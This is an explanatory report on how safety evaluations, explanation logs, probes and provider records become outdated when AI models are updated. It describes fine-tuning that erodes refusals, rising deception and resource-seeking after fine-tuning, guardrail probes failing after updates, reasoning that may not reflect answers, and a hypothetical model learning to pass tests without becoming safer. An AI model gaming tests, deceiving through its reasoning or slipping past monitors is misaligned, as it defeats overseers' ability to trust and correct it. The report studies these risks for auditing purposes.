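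Few companies would fine-tune a model on deliberately bad answers, but harmless data can also put a safety record out of date. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using ordinary public datasets. Most runs used 1,600 examples and trained a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of these requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

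The type of data mattered more than its subject. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after light training on general instructions and answers. After the same amount of training on maths problems or medical exam questions, it still refused nearly all of them. Versions of one model trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 5 points in the median case and by as much as 26. A bank that fine-tunes a purchased chatbot on its own customer-service transcripts therefore cannot assume that the refusal rates in the developer's system card still apply.

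### Repeat tests that get the change wrong

Repeating a test after each update can still miss a change or misjudge its direction, partly because a single score can hide the change. Domingues and colleagues ran the eight standard questions from the original emergent-misalignment study alongside their own tests of eight separate behaviours. Fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on one set of bad maths answers each gave a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions. On the longer tests, the insecure code had increased discrimination by 0.18 and the maths answers had increased deception by 0.31.

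The settings used for the repeat can hide even more. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One test measured whether the model would turn down options that gave it more resources or autonomy than its task needed. Kaplan first sampled every model twice, and two readings of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points. The table shows how much less often the model gave the acceptable answer than a version trained only on good advice.

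| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers is indistinguishable from the one trained on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights show a drop of 30 points and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on. An auditor who tested the default setting, with reasoning on, after this update would correctly report no detectable change. If the operator later switched reasoning off to save money (a serving change), the report would become seriously misleading even though the weights stayed the same. Kaplan tested only two small models, and only one of them can reason before answering, so it is unclear how widely this result applies.

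Statistical error can even turn a deterioration into an apparent improvement. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied audits that run an updated model and its unchanged original on the same fresh cases. Such paired audits remove data drift from the comparison. If the lender kept its January model, it could use one to ask whether its updates had made approvals more equal. The quantity to estimate is

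D = (100/T) · Σ ( |g_u(t)| − |g_f(t)| )

where T is the number of reporting periods and the sum runs over all of them. In period t, g_u(t) is the gap between two groups under the updated model, and g_f(t) is the gap under the frozen original. For the lender, the gap could be the difference in approval rates among applicants who would in fact repay. A negative D means that updating reduced the disparity on average.

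Taking absolute values biases the estimate of D. Suppose the original model approves 50% of good applicants in both groups, while the updated one approves 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The true D is +5 points. In a finite sample, the original model's approval rates will almost never be exactly equal, and taking the absolute value turns every chance difference into a positive gap. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, this false gap averages about 2 points. Subtracting it from the updated model's gap gives an average estimate of about +3 points. Combining ten such periods cuts the spread of the estimates by more than two-thirds but does not remove the bias, so the auditor becomes more confident in a figure that is too low.

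Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of updated models for which they could work out the true change. Each audit had ten periods of 1,250 observations and reached a conclusion only if its uncertainty interval was clear of a margin of half a percentage point. They calculated the intervals in two standard ways from the same data:

| Type of interval | Correct conclusion | Wrong conclusion | Inconclusive |
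|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The two kinds of interval are equally wide but sit in different places around the estimate. An organisation that wanted clear answers would probably prefer the second kind, but about one in ten conclusions based on it was wrong, compared with one in 27 for the first. Of the 43 errors, 13 were false findings that updating had reduced the disparity. In one audit, chosen afterwards as an illustration, the estimate was a reduction of 1.9 points when the disparity had grown by 2.1.

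False findings of improvement were still rare in this simulation. Usually, 12,500 labelled observations weren't enough to reach any conclusion, and many real organisations will have fewer. Ceross and Zhu note that even a real reduction in the gap may come from the model becoming worse for the group it used to serve better, so they recommend reporting each group's rates as well as the difference.

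### Records of what a model can do

The tests described so far mostly concern what a model tends to do, whereas a capability record describes what it can do when someone tries to get the best out of it. Capability records go out of date differently because newer models are usually more capable, so an old record is likely to understate what the current model can do.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. This is a case of replacement, so the failed attempts remain a correct record of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company that applies them to OpenAI's current models will underestimate the risk.

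A capability record can also become outdated while the weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 the prime-number questions in two ways. It got 59.6% right when the prompt asked only for a yes or no, and 84.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator who had tried only the first prompt would have recorded a much weaker model, and that record could have become outdated as soon as someone tried the second. Giving an agent better software tools could also make its capability record outdated.

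Recorded successes and failures deserve different treatment. If a snapshot completed a task, the system the testers used could do it, and later discoveries about prompting will not change that. A failure shows only that the testers did not succeed with the prompts, tools and time they had. For a dangerous capability, the reassuring result is a failure, which later testing is more likely to overturn. A record of failure is much more useful if it includes a full account of what the testers tried.

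Even a recorded success may no longer apply after a weight update. The prompt that had worked for GPT-4 in March 2023 no longer helped the June version. It is hard to say whether the June version had lost the ability to test for primes, because it hardly ever wrote out the steps. Its accuracy may have fallen mainly because its behaviour changed, though the result looked like a loss of capability.

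The fine-tuning experiments suggest that general abilities often change less than conduct. Domingues and colleagues gave their models three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. After training on the misaligning datasets, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original average, and the other two lost about 6 or 7 points. All eight gave incoherent answers more often, though the increase was tiny for the two newest models. Cao and colleagues similarly found that even the fine-tuned models that complied with most harmful requests still distinguished them internally from harmless ones, almost as clearly as before fine-tuning.

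Audit records could also become outdated when models learn from live use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them legitimately. The assistant becomes better at attacking software without anyone intending it, and after six months its original capability evaluation no longer describes it. The example comes with no data. Testing such a model continuously might not solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

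## When the logged reasons no longer apply

An update can leave a decision exactly as it was and still put the stored explanation of that decision out of date. Take a lender with a simpler rule than the one in `credit-scorer`. In January it approves a loan if

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 60

with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 12 scores 54, and the lender refuses. It tells the applicant to cut the debts by 2, which would bring the score up to 60. The lender then retrains its model, and the rule becomes

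2 × income − 2 × debt ≥ 75

| | January rule | Retrained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original application (debts of 12) | 54: refusal | 66: refusal |
| Same applicant after taking the advice (debts of 10) | 60: approval | 70: refusal |
| Cut in debt needed | 2 | 4.5 |

The advice in the file no longer works, but an auditor who reran the January application on the new model would get a second refusal and might conclude that nothing had changed for this applicant. The reason for choosing debt over income no longer applies either. In January the applicant could pass by cutting debt by 2 or by earning 3 more, so cutting debt was the smaller change. Under the new rule, the applicant would have to cut debt by 4.5 or earn 4.5 more.

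Retraining can also make a lender's requirements easier to meet. The lender using `credit-scorer` told applicant 4471 to reduce debts to 36% of income. After the March retraining, the applicant would only need to reduce them to about 43%, assuming one missed payment. The old advice still works, but anyone who follows it will pay off more debt than necessary.

### Why small updates defeat so much advice

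Researchers call this kind of advice a counterfactual explanation, meaning the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. If model f rejects an applicant x, the explanation gives the closest point x′ that f would approve, where closeness is measured by a distance d(x, x′). If a new model g replaces f, the advice is still valid if g also approves x′.

The trouble comes from asking for the *smallest* change, because it takes the applicant just over the pass mark and leaves almost no margin. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, showed that under a small random shift in the model, cheaper advice is at least as likely to fail as more expensive advice. ("Recourse" is the usual term for a way of getting an unfavourable decision reversed.) They also derived a failure rate for a linear model whose boundary moves a distance δ against applicants:

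P(failure) = 1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If the boundary moves by that distance, 63% of the advice fails.

The three then tested this on real data. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it had classified unfavourably, trained the same type of model on a newer or corrected dataset, and counted how much of the advice failed under the new model. The table gives the results for bail records from 1978 and 1980. One method searches for the nearest successful change, and the other uses only values that already occur in the data.

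| Type of model | Accuracy, old and new | Failures, nearest change | Failures, values in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94%, 95.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Support vector machine | 81%, 78.9% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Small neural network | 99%, 99.4% | 91.4% | 19.3% |
| Large neural network | 99%, 99.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100%, 99.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

It is hard to estimate a general failure rate from these results. One comparison, between school pupils in Jordan and Kuwait, involves about 250 pupils and a change of country, which makes it quite different from an ordinary update. Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether advice still works, since the logistic regression became slightly more accurate while nearly all of its advice failed.

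In a more recent benchmark, *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested different kinds of update separately. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each. Some versions had new or missing training data, others a different architecture, and others only a different random starting point. Advice from the ordinary nearest-change method survived between 52% and 68% of the alterations, depending on the dataset. Yet no kind of alteration changed more than about 5% of the networks' predictions on average.

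These two figures are compatible because few ordinary cases lie close to the boundary, whereas the advice is designed to move people there. A lender that checks an update by counting changed decisions could therefore see 95% agreement and not notice that a large share of its outstanding advice no longer works. An update can invalidate advice even without new data. On a dataset of breast tumours, retraining on the same cases from a different random start invalidated half of the advice.

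### Robust recourse and its price

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes a method, ROAR, for giving applicants advice that should still work after the model is retrained. ROAR looks for a change that would succeed even under the least favourable model within a stated range. The paper includes a proof that there is an upper limit on how much more the applicant must change as a result.

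Advice that allows for more possible models can lead the January applicant to pay off more debt than necessary. If the lender expects either to keep its rule or to adopt the retrained one, cutting debt by 4,500 works in both cases. If it allows for any combination of the two debt weights and the two pass marks, the worst case is a weight of 3 with a pass mark of 75, which requires a cut of 7,000. If the lender then keeps its current model, the applicant will have paid off 7,000 when 2,000 would have been enough.

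Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the tradeoff on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. Distance here is the average change across 20 facts about the applicant, each scaled by how much it normally varies.

| Method | What the advice has to withstand | Survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest change | Nothing beyond the current model | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| ROAR | The worst case in a range of models | 92.7% | 0.477 |
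| APΔS | Small random changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | A sample of retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced | Small variations in the applicant's data | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher standard | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Advice that is nearly certain to survive a model update requires two to three times as much change from the applicant. But APΔS did far better than the ordinary method while requiring less change, so making advice robust does not always require such large changes. Its success depended on the data, however. On the tumour dataset, only 58.5% of its advice survived overall, and 11% survived a new random start. With ROAR, 7% of the advice on the credit data failed on the original model, before any update. The benchmark treats every fact about a person as changeable, so it somewhat understates the change required in every case.

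Even RobX can fail when a model keeps updating. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) generated RobX advice and then let the models learn from 2,000 further simulated cases. On one of three data streams, only 29% of the advice still worked for a linear model and 35% for a decision tree. On the second stream the figures were 75% and 71%, and on the third almost all of the advice still worked. They could keep at least 95% of the advice working by adjusting it after every ten cases. This takes little compute, but each adjustment gives the applicant a new target, possibly after months of work towards the old one.

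### Whether a reason has to last

An ombudsman settling a complaint about a decision made in January needs the explanation logged for that decision, even if the model has since changed. For this purpose, a reason only has to be true of the decision it explained.

Advice is different because it concerns a future application. Rawal and colleagues treat it as a promise that the lender should keep by approving anyone who follows it in full. In 2020 Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi called it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when someone follows the advice and a retrained model still rejects them. They argued that these events undermine trust in lenders.

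A lender could keep the promise by judging returning applicants under the January rule for a fixed period. The January applicant would then get a loan with a score of 70 when everyone else needs 75, and if the new rule predicts repayment better, some of these loans will go bad. Putting an expiry date on the advice costs the lender less but leaves the risk with the applicant. Either seems better than advice with no date, which an applicant can reasonably take as a standing offer. (What the law requires of an explanation is a separate matter, for a later section.)

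The objection also depends on the stored reason being the actual reason for the original decision. Anyone can check this for a three-term formula, but it is often doubtful for a language model.

### Written reasoning as a log

A language model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before its answer, may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" when it does.

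*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes a way to test a model's stated reasons by altering its inputs. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and writes that a missed payment was decisive. The tester deletes the missed payment and asks again. If the model still recommends refusal, the stated reason fails the test, unless the model's reasoning also mentioned another sufficient reason to refuse.

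*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how many of a model's written reasoning steps its answer needed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative, about 14% of its steps were necessary. Asking the model to justify each step increased the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6 but raised the necessary share only to 15.4%. A different prompt raised the share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The share may be much higher on difficult problems, since a model can probably do this easy task without reasoning.

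The paper concludes that faithfulness is a property of the model and that prompting cannot produce it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. The second view fits the results better, because one change of prompt nearly doubled the necessary share. A good faithfulness score on arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that a log of loan recommendations is faithful, even when the same model snapshot produced both the arithmetic and the log.

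Further training can change the relation between reasoning and answer in either direction:

- *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that discourages shortcuts from the question straight to the answer. On arithmetic with hints, code repair and mathematics, the trained models' reasoning became more faithful and revealed more of the shortcuts they took.
- *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) also reports higher faithfulness scores after training on preferred examples of reasoning.
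- *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) suggests that training can cause a model's private reasoning and its final answer to diverge, though this is a hypothesis.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) provides some evidence of stability, finding that larger models follow their written steps more closely, independently of post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant). If so, switching to a smaller, cheaper model could make stored reasoning a worse guide, even if the new model's reasoning reads just as well.

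A log of a model's written reasoning remains an accurate record of what the model wrote. Its value as an explanation depends on the version that wrote it. Testing that explanation with altered inputs requires running the same version again, which an outside investigator cannot do once the provider has retired it.

### Probes that read a model's internal state

Developers can also record what happens inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, and gives a score

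s = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are fixed when the developer trains the probe. If s reaches a threshold T, the system flags the request, for instance as harmful. A logged flag is thus a kind of explanation record. After a weight update the same text produces different activations, while w, b and T stay as they were.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two small open models in 2,520 combinations of probe, update, layer and training run. The study measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Quantization alone lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in under 4% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. AUC fell by that much in 57% of all cases for probes that detect personal data,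 compared with 8% for probes that separate requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning for refusal.

In most cases the information was still in the model, but the old probe was reading the wrong direction. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair, which needs no labels, also worked in all 111 cases that needed one. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns a conversion from the new activations to the old ones, so it requires the old weights.

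Other probes carry over without repair. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to each model's chat and reasoning successors. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A 30° rotation should leave cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept 88% to 98% of it in the reasoning models, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

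The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos selected the best layer for each probe and studied only unsafe prompts, while Duan counted six fixed layers and included the fragile personal-data probes.

A logged flag can change meaning even when the AUC stays good. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and compared the rates before and after public model updates. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

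In that worst case, 10,000 harmless requests would produce about 100 flags in the old log and 1,500 in the new one. A reader who did not know about the update could easily mistake the increase for a wave of dangerous requests. In the first nine comparisons, using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the rate of false flags back to its target.

A probe may also stay accurate while the information it detects influences the output less. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of details from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but newly fitted probes detected those details about as well as before. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise reports that post-training changes how models use what they represent. So an old finding that a model "knew" something can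 remain true of a later version that no longer acts on it.

### Circuit descriptions after fine-tuning

A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together carry out a task, and a circuit description is the most detailed explanation of a model's behaviour researchers can currently give. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit in Llama-7B that keeps track of objects. Given text such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", the model has to complete "Box F contains the". The circuit, made up of 72 attention heads (components that move information between words), matched the full model's accuracy of 66%.

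They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. The circuit achieved 97% of the full model's accuracy in a version trained on conversations, and 89% and 88% in two versions trained on arithmetic. The two arithmetic versions had become better at the task, with an accuracy of 82%, and their own circuits had about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The old description was still correct about the heads it covered, but it left out most of the heads now involved.

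Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that this result holds because Llama-7B could already do the task. They fine-tuned models on mathematical problems the models had been bad at. Most components of the circuits stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. An old circuit description is probably more accurate after an update that improves an existing skill than after one that teaches a new one. All of this evidence comes from models with at most about 7 billion weights, on tasks much simpler than deciding on a loan.

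## Establishing which model produced a log entry

When a program calls a language model through an API, the model name in the log is a label chosen by the provider. An alias such as `gpt-4o` does not identify the particular model that produced an answer. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in programs that use language models, therefore recommends requesting a dated snapshot, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, and recording its name with every run.

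If a log entry records only an alias, its date may be enough to identify the model, provided that the provider published which model the alias referred to on that date. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind the single name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. A reader who finds that name in a dated entry can look up the release then in service. Without a date, any of the ten could have produced the entry. Even with a date, the reader can't use DeepSeek's release notes to identify changes that the company left out of them.

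A snapshot name is stronger evidence, but it covers only the weights. Soto Valero (2026), in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, compares a hosted model to a third-party software library and says that pinning the model's name does not pin the computation behind it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model's answers changed after June under a pinned name. One component of the bias under study halved, while a closely related one did not change. When the researchers requested maximum reasoning effort to recover the earlier behaviour, the model reasoned before every answer, whereas in June it had done so 59% of the time. They advise recording dates and the results of some fixed tests along with the model name.

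The model name returned with each response has the same weakness, because it is the provider's own statement. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that discloses in its responses how it routed the request.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) measures how much an outsider can find out about changes to a deployed model. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI, that mostly serve models made by others. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, plus four that apply only to hosts.

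One rater answered all the questions using public documents and ordinary API access, and kept a passage of evidence for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. No one else scored the companies independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
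| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Names documented as fixed snapshots | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog entries about changed behaviour in existing models | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias currently means | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to trace a response to the evaluation of the model that gave it | 0 of 9 |
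| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The companies announce new models much more reliably than they announce changes to models already in service. Chatbots are even harder to trace, because none of the seven companies scored on this point discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running. Someone with a saved conversation therefore cannot match it to a snapshot in the API.

The total scores range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37, and average 16.4. They are less informative than the individual answers. For example, Cohere has the highest percentage of the points that apply to it, but its terms of use forbid customers from benchmarking its models.

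### Where the chain of custody breaks

Police keep a chain of custody to show that an item produced in court is the one they collected at the scene. Abraham and Bucknall use the term for the links between a published evaluation and the exact system that answers users. They count a chain as complete only if the evaluation names a unique snapshot, outsiders can still call that snapshot, and the report explains the method well enough for someone else to repeat the test. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies they examined.

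GPT-5 is one of the most thoroughly documented models in the sample, but even its log entries cannot be matched with certainty to published safety results. Suppose an auditor has a log entry from `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and wants to know how that model did on OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives scores for each category of harm, but they are listed under the product-line names `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, and OpenAI does not state in the card which dated snapshot produced them. The date in the log matches GPT-5's launch, so the auditor can reasonably guess that this snapshot was the one tested, but she cannot confirm it. She also cannot establish which revision of OpenAI's usage policy governed the tested system, because the policy applies to the whole service. She could repeat the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems, which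 might discourage her.

Anthropic comes closest to a complete chain. It states that it ran the evaluations reported in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. However, some dangerous-capability scores are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but such a score does not describe the model that customers use. When an answer is labelled with the snapshot's name, customers also have only Anthropic's word that the tested weights, prompts and filters produced it.

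The host Replicate shows that a firmer link is possible. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code computed from the version's contents, so that changing a single bit would produce a different code. Old versions remain available under their hashes. An evaluator who records the hash with a test result can therefore check later that a deployment is identical to the one tested. There are limits to this. A customer who cannot recompute the hash still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, and the hash covers only what went into its calculation. A company such as OpenAI would have to include its filters, system prompts and routing rules to get the same assurance for a chatbot. (An organisation that holds its own weights can hash them itself.)

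The host also matters when a log entry names an open model or one that several companies sell. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on the two services. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Another host can also keep a model available to investigators after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September, so the model behind an old log could still be queried for another 143 days.

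### Notice periods and contracts

If a provider gave long and reliable notice of every change, its customers could test the old model while it was still available. To see what providers promise, Facchini collected 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of five model providers and Together AI, all accessed on 29 October 2026. Facchini sorted the passages alone, with help from a language model, so the categories are one person's reading.

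| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice for standard models | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | `mistral-large-2411`: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | `claude-fable-5-1`: still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is documented |
| Google | None | `gemini-2.0-flash`: about 3.5 months |

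In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice given with the provider's stated period, the notice was half as long. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` on 14 January 2027, which gave users three months' notice instead of the stated six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers fall short. Even six months' notice would cover only half of the year for which a New York bias audit remains usable.

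None of the contracts commits the provider to keeping a particular model the same or announcing changes to it. All of them let the provider change or discontinue the service, and Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation, which it can edit, not in its commercial terms. Facchini read only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

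A specific-looking model name can come to refer to a different model within weeks, as `gemini-3.7-flash` did. Google released the model on 13 August 2026 (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*) and its successor on 2 September (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*). On 8 October, eight weeks after the first release, Google redirected the older name to the successor. Log entries from September and November can therefore carry the same name but come from different models, one of which showed a clearly stronger preference for founders from elite universities in Facchini's audit. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but according to Facchini nothing in the model's response reveals it.

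The redirect has a date. Facchini found that providers generally date replacements and retirements but not changes in how they serve an unchanged model. OpenAI, for example, tells customers that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. An investigator can infer that a 2026 log probably spans several such changes, but can't tell where in the log they fall.

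### Comparing two samples of answers

Researchers have developed tests that outsiders can use to look for undisclosed model changes with only ordinary API access. The main difficulty is that a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Kaplan notes that in the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen and colleagues, the same version's answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when it was asked again. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same two open models, choosing the most probable word at each step. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

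A two-sample test allows for this variation by asking whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose the following procedure:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs were snippets of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference and ten from the API under test. The reference can be the published weights of an open model, or the same API at an earlier date.
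3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, token by token, and count the positions at which they agree.
4. Calculate how much more the answers within each set resemble one another than they resemble answers in the other set.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

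Leaving aside a scaling factor, the quantity in step 4 is

D = s(R, R) + s(A, A) − 2 · s(R, A)

where s(R, R) is the average agreement between two reference answers, s(A, A) the average between two API answers, and s(R, A) the average between one of each. If all three averages are 12 positions out of 50, D is 0. If the mixed pairs agree at only 9 positions, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written) with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected all replacements of one model by another, except within the Llama family, where the detection rate for some pairs was about 75%. When applied to answers about Wikipedia articles, it also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time, which fits the evidence that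 narrow training has broad effects.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven returned answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. No single test cost more than a dollar. The output of Perplexity's version of one model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Liang, a co-author, disclosed in the paper that he is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The tests compared endpoints with the published weights and do not show that any endpoint changed over time, since a host that had served the same quantized model from the first day would also fail.

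### Tracking the probabilities behind one token

Detecting when a model changed requires frequent testing, which becomes expensive. A cheaper method uses log probabilities. Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. These values reveal far more than the chosen token does, because they can shift slightly while the token stays the same.

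Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. They do this ten times on each of two occasions and calculate

S = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of candidate tokens, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i on the first and second occasions. If three tokens average −0.9, −1.4 and −2.3 at first and −1.1, −1.3 and −2.6 later, S is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. Log probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, so the method again uses shuffling to judge whether S is larger than chance would produce.

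To measure the method's accuracy, the team made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it less reliably detected fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

The team monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for over four months. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they counted a change only when S was very large compared with the endpoint's own history. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open models, whose users might expect the most stability, and none were in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. When the team asked four of the companies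 about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on access providers may not give. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities it needs. Providers can also block the cheapest form of the test, intentionally or not, by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter.

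### Inputs on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for "border inputs", for which two tokens are tied as the model's most probable next token. If only those two tokens matter and the first has a score g higher than the second, the probability of the first at temperature T is

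p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

With a perfect tie, g is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 50.25%, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 99.995%, and the second token almost never appears. For an input with a clear favourite, the same update has no visible effect, because the model already produced the favourite every time.

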